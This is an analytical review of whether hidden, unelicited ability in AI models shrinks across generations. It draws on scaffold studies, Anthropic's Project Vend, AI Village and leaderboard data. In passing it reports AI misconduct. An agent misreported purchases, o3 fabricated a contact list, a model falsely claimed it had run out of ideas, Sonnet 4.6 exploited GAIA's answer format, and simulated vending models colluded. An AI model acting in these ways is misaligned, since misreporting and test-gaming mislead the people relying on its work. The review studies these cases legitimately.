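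The premise that the largest gains come first also looks doubtful. People first find the gains that are easy to look for, and these need not be large. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try a new prompt in a minute, whereas reasoning training needed a large company, tasks that a computer could check, and much experimentation. Reasoning training came about two years after the main papers on chain-of-thought prompting and, on Epoch AI's rough figures, produced at least as large a gain.

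However, none of this is evidence that the overhang has grown since GPT-4 came out in 2023. If reasoning training brought out abilities that earlier models already had, then those models had a larger overhang than people thought, and the newer models have a smaller one. The episode is a reason not to be confident that little overhang remains.

The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics, but barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspected that tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, but noted exceptions, such as a test of creative open-ended answers on which reasoning models did well. Where RL has had little to reward, even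 easy gains may remain. The argument for a shrinking overhang is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming.

In August 2025 Epoch AI expected high returns from further reasoning training for at least another year, because the approach was new and developers had probably missed many easy improvements. Progress since then has been fast, but new pretraining, more RL and better scaffolds all contributed, and nobody has isolated how much came from eliciting capabilities the models already had.

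### Methods that work only on better models

Even if developers build every known method into each new model, the model may respond to methods that did nothing for its predecessors. Davidson and colleagues give several early examples. Adding solved examples to the prompt did little for small versions of GPT-3 but helped the large ones. Small versions of Toolformer, which was trained to use a calculator and a search engine, struggled to learn how. Davidson and colleagues expected larger models to make further methods worthwhile.

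Recent scaffolds show some gains disappearing while others appear. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they made the scaffold stop periodically and hand over to a fresh copy of the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished tasks early, and the handovers became "dead weight". The same post also describes a gain that appeared as models improved. Anthropic had originally given each agent a single computing environment because earlier models could not manage several, but this became a limitation once more capable models could.

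In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold for building whole applications in which one agent planned the work, another wrote the code and a third tested it. With Opus 4.6, he could drop the rule that the coding agent should build one feature at a time. The planner still helped, because without it the model built applications with fewer features. The tester was no longer needed for work the model could do reliably alone, but it still caught problems in the hardest parts. Bob (2026), in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the space of useful combinations "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves."

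This was one engineer's experience on a few projects, and it doesn't show whether the new gains were as large as the ones that had disappeared. Better models also don't always gain more from a given method. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that having a model repeatedly correct its own reasoning added the most accuracy per unit of compute on smaller models. Even chain-of-thought prompting showed no clear increase in benefit between models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters on seven of the eight datasets in the second set of results that Davidson and colleagues used.

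### Telling a shrinking stock from a refilled one

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let S be the overhang when a model is released, a the share of it that people find and developers build into the next model, and r the new hidden ability that the next model brings with it. Then

next overhang = (1 − a) × S + r

Suppose the overhang starts at 30 points and developers absorb 40% of it with each new model. If new models bring no hidden ability, the overhang falls to 18, then 10.8, then 6.5. If each brings 12 points, it stays at 30. If each brings 20, it rises to 38, then 42.8, and approaches 50. The overhang shrinks only if new models add less hidden ability than developers absorb. The argument has to show this, as well as showing that people find the easy gains first and developers absorb them.

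Researchers can observe the gains people find in each generation (a × S in this model), but not S or r. With no replacement, these gains fall from 12 points to 7.2 and then 4.3. With full replacement, they stay at 12. If each new model brings 20 points, they rise from 12 to 15.2 and then 17.1. Gains are comparable across generations only if people search equally hard and for equally long each time.

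Gains decline for a while and then jump when a new kind of method appears. Before the jump, the record looks the same as it would if the remaining gains were running out. The two clearest jumps since GPT-3 appeared in 2020 came from chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training, and two events in six years are too few to predict when another might come.

When a jump occurs, researchers can learn more by trying the new method on older models. If it works on them too, as chain-of-thought prompting did on GPT-3, the older models already had the ability. If it works only on the newest model, as with Anthropic's multiple computing environments, that model has added a new ability to elicit, and r is greater than zero. A fair test would need to adapt the method to each model.

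Gains can also appear to shrink because of the unit used to measure them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared how much models improved when they answered each question eight times instead of once. Four models with reasoning gained 1.1 percentage points on average, and four without it gained 3.5. But the reasoning models started at about 95% to 96% accuracy, and the others at between 84% and 90%. As a share of the improvement still possible, the gains were almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%, so the gap in percentage points does not show that reasoning training used up two-thirds of the benefit of repeated attempts.

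An earlier version of the paper presented the threefold difference as a real effect. The difference also depended on the test. Models without reasoning gained more on three of five datasets, but on a set of competition mathematics problems, the reasoning models gained 9.2 points and the others gained 4.7.

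## Competition between developers

People find hidden ability in a model mostly when someone pays them to look for it. Competition gives companies a reason to pay, because a company that gets more work out of a model can win customers or cut its costs. But competition also draws engineers to the next model before anyone understands the current one well. Whether the overhang grows or shrinks depends partly on which of these pressures is stronger, and that differs between tasks.

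### Who profits from better elicitation

Companies that use AI agents heavily have a financial incentive to improve their scaffolds. According to one company's account, relayed by the software blogger Simon Willison, a swarm of agents develops its product, Spawn, and the tokens cost more than $3 million a month, thirty times the company's payroll. A scaffold that let the agents do the same work with 10% fewer tokens would save the company about $300,000 a month.

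Other companies sell elicitation as a product. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, competes with Claude Code partly on how much useful work each gets from a model. In the 2025 discussion of Alfour's post, one participant had the impression that Anthropic had deliberately post-trained its models to use Cursor's tools, and that this made them much better in Cursor than OpenAI's models before GPT-5. Another pointed out that ideas from one coding product spread to others. Competition can therefore make one company's discovery common practice within a few months.

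Companies may also keep their best elicitation methods secret. A secret method still narrows the overhang, because the company has got the model to show more of what it can do. But outside testers who rely on published results would keep underestimating the model.

### Models that last a few months

Scher emphasises how little time anyone spends on a model. He estimates that the field works with each base model for a little under a year and with each flagship version for only a few months. He adds that OpenAI releases a new best model about every 3.5 months, and that Chinese companies train a new flagship base model every eight months on average. He got both averages from ChatGPT, so they need checking.

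Anthropic's recent releases have come even faster. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. Wikipedia's *Claude* gives 28 May as the release date of Opus 4.8, and by 3 August Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had published results for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore replaced its newest Opus model three times in about six months. It replaces its smaller models less often. At the start of June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been the newest Sonnet for more than three months, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been the newest Haiku for more than seven.

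These intervals measure how often the flagship changes, but engineers may have to start again less often. Some of the releases may share a base model, in which case more of what people learned about one version should apply to the next. Customers can also keep using an older model for a while after its successor appears.

Scher argues that the tasks also change. Companies focused on chatbots in 2023 and 2024, then mostly on programming agents in 2025 and 2026, so some of what they learned about eliciting good conversation didn't help much with the new work. He suggests that BERT and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, may be among the last models that people elicited thoroughly. Researchers worked on both for years, and no recent flagship has had comparable attention, though that work doesn't prove that nothing was left to find.

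One commenter compared elicitation to multi-core processors, which chipmakers turned to only after the older way of making a single core faster had stopped working. Similarly, AI companies may ignore worthwhile elicitation methods as long as pretraining and post-training bring better returns. If so, part of the overhang is unused capability that companies would start to draw on if returns from training fell.

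### How replacement changes the value of a method

Suppose that an elicitation method takes three months to develop and works on only one model:

months of use = model's lifetime − development time

An elicitation method that takes three months to develop is useful for nine months if the model lasts 12 months, but for only one month if the model lasts four. Cutting the model's lifetime by two-thirds therefore cuts the method's useful period by almost 90%. If a new flagship came out every two months, the model would be out of date before the method was ready.

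The result changes if the method transfers. If it works equally well on every later model, replacement costs nothing, and over two years the method gives 21 months of use on either schedule. Often it will transfer only partly. Let L be each model's lifetime in months, d the development time, and t the share of the benefit that survives each replacement. If companies go on using the method indefinitely, its total value, in months of full benefit, is

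(L − d) + tL + t²L + … = (L − d) + L × t / (1 − t)

| Benefit that survives each replacement | 12-month models | 4-month models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 |
| Half | 21 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 33 | 9 |

When models are replaced every four months, a method that keeps two-thirds of its benefit at each replacement provides as much total benefit as one that works on only a single model used for 12 months. The table probably overstates the disadvantage of fast replacement, since models released four months apart should differ less than models released a year apart.

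Developers that replace their models quickly have more reason to work on general methods, such as better tools and new RL tasks, than on methods that suit one model's quirks. Anthropic, for example, used periodic handovers between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a problem that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had, so the method didn't last. Most of the overhang that remains in a current model may be gains that take model-specific work to find.

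Whether a method is worth developing also depends on how much a company spends on tokens. If the method costs $150,000 to develop and cuts token use by 10%, a company that spends $3 million a month on tokens saves $300,000, twice that cost, in one month of use. A company that spends $2,000 a month would save only $1,800 in nine months, so it has no reason to develop the method even for a model that lasts a year.

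### Coding and less profitable tasks

Coding receives intensive RL and scaffold development because it earns AI companies a great deal of money and computers can check much of the work. Running a shop or operating a computer through its graphical interface has received less. One participant in the 2025 thread guessed that Claude Code had received at least ten times as many hours of scaffold work as either Vending-Bench or AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. This was an outsider's guess, but another participant, who disagreed about what the agents' failures showed, also thought coding had received far more effort.

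Performance on a neglected task can improve quickly once companies see a product in it, even if the task had looked like a persistent weakness. *The machine that learned to click* describes how a start-up called Simular built an agent that operated a computer successfully about 20% of the time. Fourteen months later, its successor scored 72.6% on OSWorld, a set of real desktop tasks where the human baseline is 72.36%. Simular announced the result in December 2025, along with a Microsoft partnership to pilot the technology. The underlying models also improved during those months, so the rise can't be attributed to better elicitation alone.

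### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices, but the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. After an employee questioned the staff discount because almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

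Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and customer-tracking software. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, and suggested that RL might eventually reward sound business decisions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which Anthropic had trained specifically for the job. Claudius now had customer-tracking software, a web browser, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It largely stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a prompt that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a product request.

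Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the AI executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

The second phase fits the view that poor scaffolding had hidden some of the model's ability, but it can't show how much, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts together. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs had bought a laser-etching machine that made the metal cubes easier to sell at a profit. A cleaner test would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 the old ones, with similar customers. If the older model made money with the new tools, its losses in the first phase would have been largely a failure of elicitation.

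The agents still made mistakes. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An engineer could add a rule against each mistake afterwards, but that would not show that the model could have recognised the problem by itself.

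By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying of the business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Petersson has an interest in that conclusion, and his company's simulation results are less favorable. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a simulated year, and the best models make only a small fraction of that.

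Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version of the simulation where three models ran competing machines. This can't be compared directly with the $63,000, since competition reduces profits. The real shop may be easier than the simulation, which includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Or a year of adjustments to the shop's prompts and tools may have brought out ability that the simulation misses.

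Agents have done worse on larger jobs. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent dozens of requests to another Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by many at once. A better order-tracking system might have prevented these errors.

Andon Labs has also put Luna, an agent that uses a Claude model, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Its founders gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, mainly to find out what it could and couldn't handle, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and a visiting reporter found no other customers and little worth buying (Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

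Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the staff policy it had written. A scaffold could easily show the model the policy before every staffing decision. It's less clear what tool would make Luna stock things people want. Andon Labs now offers a preview of its software to other businesses, so shopkeeping agents may start to get some of the commercial attention that coding agents already get.

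### AI Village

AI Village has produced a similar dispute. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months in which 19 models pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent had a computer, internet access and a shared chat room. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents believed it, which wasted more than eight hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

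The participant in the 2025 thread who preferred Claude Code thought that such blunders came largely from poor elicitation. They believed from experience that splitting the work among subagents, as Claude Code does, would help a model keep track of its original task. They conceded that graphical interfaces are harder than code, partly because they use tokens inefficiently, but thought that much more RL and scaffold work would close a large part of the gap. The objection that models are simply worse at using a computer than at coding applies most directly here.

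*Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes two failures that show how hard it is to decide between these views. GPT-5 spent one and a half days of a five-day goal writing a spreadsheet and trying to share it with the other agents, because it had trouble with the "Share" dialog. Grok 4, from xAI, struggled to write messages in the format its tools required. A scaffold could share the document with a direct command or correct the badly formatted messages. The direct command might reveal hidden ability if the task is to produce and share a spreadsheet, but not if the task is to operate any program through its screen. Grok 4 had similar trouble with tools elsewhere, which suggests that the Village's software was not the main cause of its failure.

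Later models did much better. In the same chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight. In another task, Opus 4.5 made 18 museum exhibits and the older model made eight. These results are evidence of progress under one set-up, but they don't measure how much either model could have done in a better one.

The Village's organisers weren't trying to find each model's limit. They chose graphical interfaces partly because website visitors could easily follow them. Tekofsky acknowledges that their general-purpose scaffold may under-elicit particular skills, and that agents might do better with text or direct connections to software. In a few experiments, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, so interference from other agents probably explains only some of the failures.

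### Dangerous abilities

Few legitimate customers will pay for better advice on making a biological weapon, and developers train models to refuse such requests. Competition therefore does little to elicit models' ability to give this advice. Some of that ability may emerge anyway, because drug companies pay for better biological research, but the steps useful only for weapons have no such market.

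The effort that companies put into their models' coding ability probably elicits the ability to carry out cyberattacks too, because finding a flaw in a program is much the same work whether someone intends to repair it or exploit it. The overhang could therefore be shrinking for cyberattacks while staying the same or growing for biological weapons. This is an inference from companies' incentives, since nobody has measured either trend.

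Where the market provides little elicitation, safety testers have to do it themselves, usually in the few weeks before a release. One participant in the 2025 thread thought this created a dilemma for public testing projects, because poor elicitation creates false confidence and good elicitation shows everyone how to get more from the models.

Attackers who download a model can keep using it after newer models are released. If they keep it for two years and spend three months developing a method, they can use that method for the remaining 21 months, even if it works on no other model. Legitimate researchers will probably have moved on to newer models long before then. A short commercial lifetime therefore makes defenders less likely to discover what an open-weight model can do, but doesn't limit how long attackers can keep looking.

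### Whether someone would already have taken the gains

In 2025, a sceptic asked for an example of a task that better elicitation would unlock. Alfour took this to be an argument from efficient markets. If a scaffold could make last year's model as useful as this year's, someone could build it and sell the result. Since nobody has done so, perhaps no such scaffold is possible.

This is a reasonable argument for coding, where many companies are looking for improvements and even a small one can quickly pay for itself. It's much weaker for tasks like keeping a small shop's accounts or making a biological weapon, where whoever looks for improvements may have no legal way to recover the cost. Even for coding, it implies only that companies have made the improvements they know how to find and can profit from soon enough. Reasoning training could improve models on some of the most commercially valuable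 tasks, yet the public had no reasoning models until late 2024.

Alfour replied that in three years people will know methods nobody can name today. But he gave more weight to doubts from people who had tried to get more from models and failed, or had watched others fail. Without this exception, no amount of failed elicitation could count against his view.

He also claimed that an hour spent learning prompting techniques still brings massive returns. That shows many users miss easy improvements, but if experts already know the techniques, the gap is in adoption rather than overhang.

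The sceptic said this view came less from market efficiency than from watching models fail in ways that seemed to reflect a lack of intelligence, such as being unable to fix difficult bugs or answer questions about unfamiliar programs with complicated logic. The sceptic found the models' thinking shallow and the help from scaffolding limited. Many of these failures probably do reflect a lack of intelligence. But GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes also looked like a lack of ability until people had it write out its working, so how a failure looks is weak evidence of its cause.

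The sceptic also argued that elicitation often depends on human effort for each task. An engineer who has to write detailed instructions for fixing one bug has done part of the work. This matters less when people can reuse the instructions. Anthropic's staff had to tell Claudius only once to check prices before quoting them, and the same instruction then applied to every new product a customer requested.

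## What tests of different scaffolds show

Reusable instructions and tools are part of the scaffold, so testers can measure what they add by running the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and comparing the scores and costs.

A model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so one scaffold may outscore another by chance. With 50 tasks, a single extra success raises the score by 2 percentage points. Testers therefore repeat each task, and many estimate the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program draws thousands of random samples from the tasks, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both scaffolds' scores for each sample. A scaffold that scores higher in nearly all the samples is probably better, but if each scores higher in about half, the test has found no difference.

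### Scaffolds that score about the same

Some readers doubt METR's time horizons because METR mostly uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether this matters by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with its earlier ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and for GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before every step.

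Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's Triframe scaffold may have been slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR checked whether the test was unfair to the companies' products. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also quadrupled Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon. Both products were still at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively and check in on the work, whereas the test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found only then that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

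METR compared each company's product with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. In METR's preliminary evidence, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The result fits METR's 2024 finding that work on scaffolds added less than OpenAI's post-training, but it covers only two models and one set of tasks.

Scaffold developers might still make slow progress, with each release bringing out a little more of a model's ability. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. With each release, the model attempted the same 50 tasks twice. The tasks were real bugs in open-source programs, taken from SWE-bench Verified.

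The average success rate was 30.5%, and some of the earliest releases had the highest, 39%. The rank correlation between release order and success rate was 0.208, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. A correlation of 1 would mean every release beat the one before it, and 0 would mean no pattern. But the average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Later releases gave the model longer instructions and led it to take more steps, and the software sent the whole conversation back to the model at every step.

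For this model and these tasks, months of scaffold development did not improve on the best performance of the early releases. That could mean that little was left to elicit, but the test's design may have hidden improvements. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, which may have cut off the later releases more often because they took more steps. Only five of the 50 tasks would take a human engineer more than an hour. The newer releases may also contain features that help only newer models, a benefit that would not be apparent in a test with one fixed model.

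Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Each scaffold also had characteristic failures that appeared with both models, such as idling until time ran out.

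A 40-fold difference in cost matters most to a user with a small budget, who might solve many tasks with the cheaper scaffold and almost none with the expensive one.

### Scaffolds that change the result

A change of scaffold nearly doubled a model's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce some of a scientific paper's results using its code and data. CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose researchers test many models in standard scaffolds to make results comparable. They reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. About a week later, they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, after the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had tried that combination and told them.

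The researchers also corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible, which raised the score in Claude Code to 95%. This second increase came from repairing the test, not better elicitation, but it shows how a test can hide gains in the strongest models. The strict grading had mattered little when the best agents scored about 20%. With Opus 4.5, however, the grading program often rejected valid solutions that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

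The researchers gave figures for three other Claude models, all from before the grading corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% | About −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Someone who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than Opus 4.1. The researchers were unsure why Claude Code helped the newer model so much more. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

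In June 2026, changes to the prompt and scaffold roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a set of optimisation tasks. The model had to work out what kind of poem a hidden judge rated highly and write instructions for a smaller model to produce such poems. It could get a limited number of ratings from the judge before submitting its final instructions. Without the changes, it used a smaller share of the available ratings as the limit rose.

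Telling the model to keep working helped little. In 13 of 15 such runs, it output a claim that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, although on average more than half of its ratings were left. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted an answer, and giving the new copy the files and a summary, worked better. Adding a note to the prompt that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible also helped. With 1,000 ratings available, this note alone tripled GPT-5.5's score.

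These gains suggest that both models had been giving up too early or exploring too little. However, the note told them that a near-perfect answer existed, which testers often don't know. On an unsolved research problem, testers can't truthfully promise this, and if they did so anyway, a model might waste its budget on something impossible.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

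If stronger models need less help from their scaffolds, the gaps between scaffolds should shrink as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, publicly registered this prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in each of three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of the 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

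One scaffold was ReAct. In another, the model played three roles in turn: a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Starace measured each model's dependence on the scaffold as

scaffold gap = highest score − lowest score

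across the three scaffolds. The table shows the gaps in percentage points after removing attempts that ended in a particular software error. The last column compares only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools.

| Model | Level 1, all scaffolds | Level 2, all scaffolds | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
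| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

At Level 1, the Claude models followed the prediction, with a large gap for the small Haiku and almost none for Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap in the study, answering 55.8% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 83.7% with a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace concluded that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

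That conclusion is reasonable, but the stronger claim that Opus depends on its scaffold more than weaker models do rests largely on how Starace handled a software error. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the testing software couldn't process, ending 314 attempts. At Level 2, Opus lost 43 of its 258 attempts in one planning scaffold and 53 in the other, but none in ReAct. If these attempts count as wrong, Opus's gap falls from 27.9 points to 14.0, and Haiku's becomes the largest at 20.2.

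The true figure for Opus is probably between 14 and 28. Counting the lost attempts as wrong assumes the model would have failed all of them, while removing them assumes it would have done as well on them as on the rest. But the error arose when the software had shortened a long conversation by deleting earlier web addresses, so it probably affected difficult questions more often than easy ones.

A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. Starace left ReAct as it came, with a web browser but no separate search tool or text editor, while the planning scaffolds had both. ReAct also made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the others, perhaps because browsing takes more steps than searching. Because Opus's gap almost disappeared when the tools were the same, much of its improvement may have come from the tools.

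Among the Claude models in that comparison, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which supports Starace's original prediction. But Haiku's large gap may be due more to one unsuitable scaffold than to a general pattern among weak models. Haiku did worse with a plan written in advance than in ReAct, even though it had better tools with the plan. Also, Gemini still had a gap of almost 11 points, despite being one of the strongest models in the study.

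Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length but switched this off to control costs. The planning scaffolds make a model think before it acts, and a reasoning model might do much of that without being told, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. They could also be partly noise. Each gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so even three equally good scaffolds would produce a small positive gap by chance. For GPT-5.5, no difference between two scaffolds was clearly real, so its gaps of 4 to 6 points may mean very little.

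### Where the weakest model gained most

Starace compared a few ready-made scaffolds, but a model may gain much more from one adapted to its failures. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) automates this adaptation. Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of an agent's attempts, finds out what went wrong, and edits the agent's prompts, tools and control software. The system then tests the edited scaffold and repeats the process for up to 15 rounds.

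The team applied it to three models on five benchmarks. The table shows each model's success rate in the original scaffold, followed by its best rate in any later round.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6% → 94.8% | 76.9% → 97.8% | 53.0% → 97.0% |
| GAIA | 73.8% → 83.5% | 73.8% → 73.8% | 20.3% → 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4% → 87.3% | 45.5% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 41.8% |
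| WebShop (online shopping) | 60.0% → 76.0% | 55.0% → 73.0% | 36.0% → 49.0% |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 89.6% → 95.0% | 76.2% → 90.7% | 93.5% → 94.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B, by far the smallest model and usually the weakest, gained 44 points on ALFWorld and 17 on GAIA, more than either of the other models. On SWE-bench Verified it tied with GPT-5.4 for the largest gain. It gained the least of the three on WebShop and τ³-Bench, but on τ³-Bench it started with the highest score and had little room to improve. The Darwin Agent Team suggests that weak models make more mistakes that a scaffold can correct.

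This is better evidence for shrinking gaps than Starace's study is for growing ones, although the result depends partly on the unit. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B gained 18.2 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6 gained only 10.9, but their gains in log-odds were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.75. On ALFWorld, the smallest model gained the most in both units.

All the gains are probably overestimates. The team tested the scaffolds only on the tasks that Opus 4.6 had used to improve them. Choosing the best of several rounds also favours lucky results. In one round, some of Sonnet 4.6's new successes on GAIA came from exploiting patterns in the answer format rather than finding the information. If weak models benefited more from this tuning to the test, their advantage would shrink on new tasks.

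GPT-5.4's results on GAIA show how easily a failed search for a better scaffold can be mistaken for the limit of a model's ability. Fifteen rounds of editing one scaffold never improved on its early best of 73.8%, because changes that helped with some questions interfered with others. GPT-5.4 reached 87.4% when the system could keep several scaffolds and send each question to the one with the best record. The first search had therefore missed at least 13.6 points.

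### Where the gains were similar

*Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that summarises earlier changes to a program and links related ones, so that a coding agent fixing a bug can see how developers solved similar problems. Two agents each write a fix, and a third chooses between them. The researchers compared this scaffold with an existing one, SWE-Agent, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

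| Model | Gain in points | Score in SWE-Agent | Score with Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.2 | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.8 | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.2 | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.6 | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3.4 | 76.4% | 79.8% |

With Chronos, five of the six models gained about 3 points, whether they started at 57% or 76%. Qwen3-Max gained twice as much, but its starting score was near the middle, so its result doesn't suggest that stronger or weaker models gain more points. Chronos did remove a larger share of failures for the strongest model, MiniMax M2.5 (14%), than for the weakest, GPT-5 Mini (7%).

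The differences are so small that many could be due to chance. Yin and colleagues ran each baseline only once. They repeated the full test only for MiniMax M2.5, whose five results ranged from 79.6% to 80.6%. The gains also came partly from using more computation. With MiniMax M2.5, a single agent that could consult the program's history gained 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on its instructions. The rest of the 3.4-point gain came from writing two fixes and choosing between them.

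### Eighteen models on one leaderboard

HAL's data cover more models than any of these experiments. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyses HAL results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark, and records the score and the cost.

Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, although some needed many more tokens to do it. In the most extreme cases, one achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that progress in AI makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so such a change of scaffold would be worth about two years of progress. When they tried to predict scores from the benchmark and the price of a run, adding which scaffold was used improved the predictions more than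 adding which model was used.

The effects varied between models. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that had the model debug its own work made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and harmed others. A model that beat another in the general scaffold had only about a 58% chance of also beating it in the specialist one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

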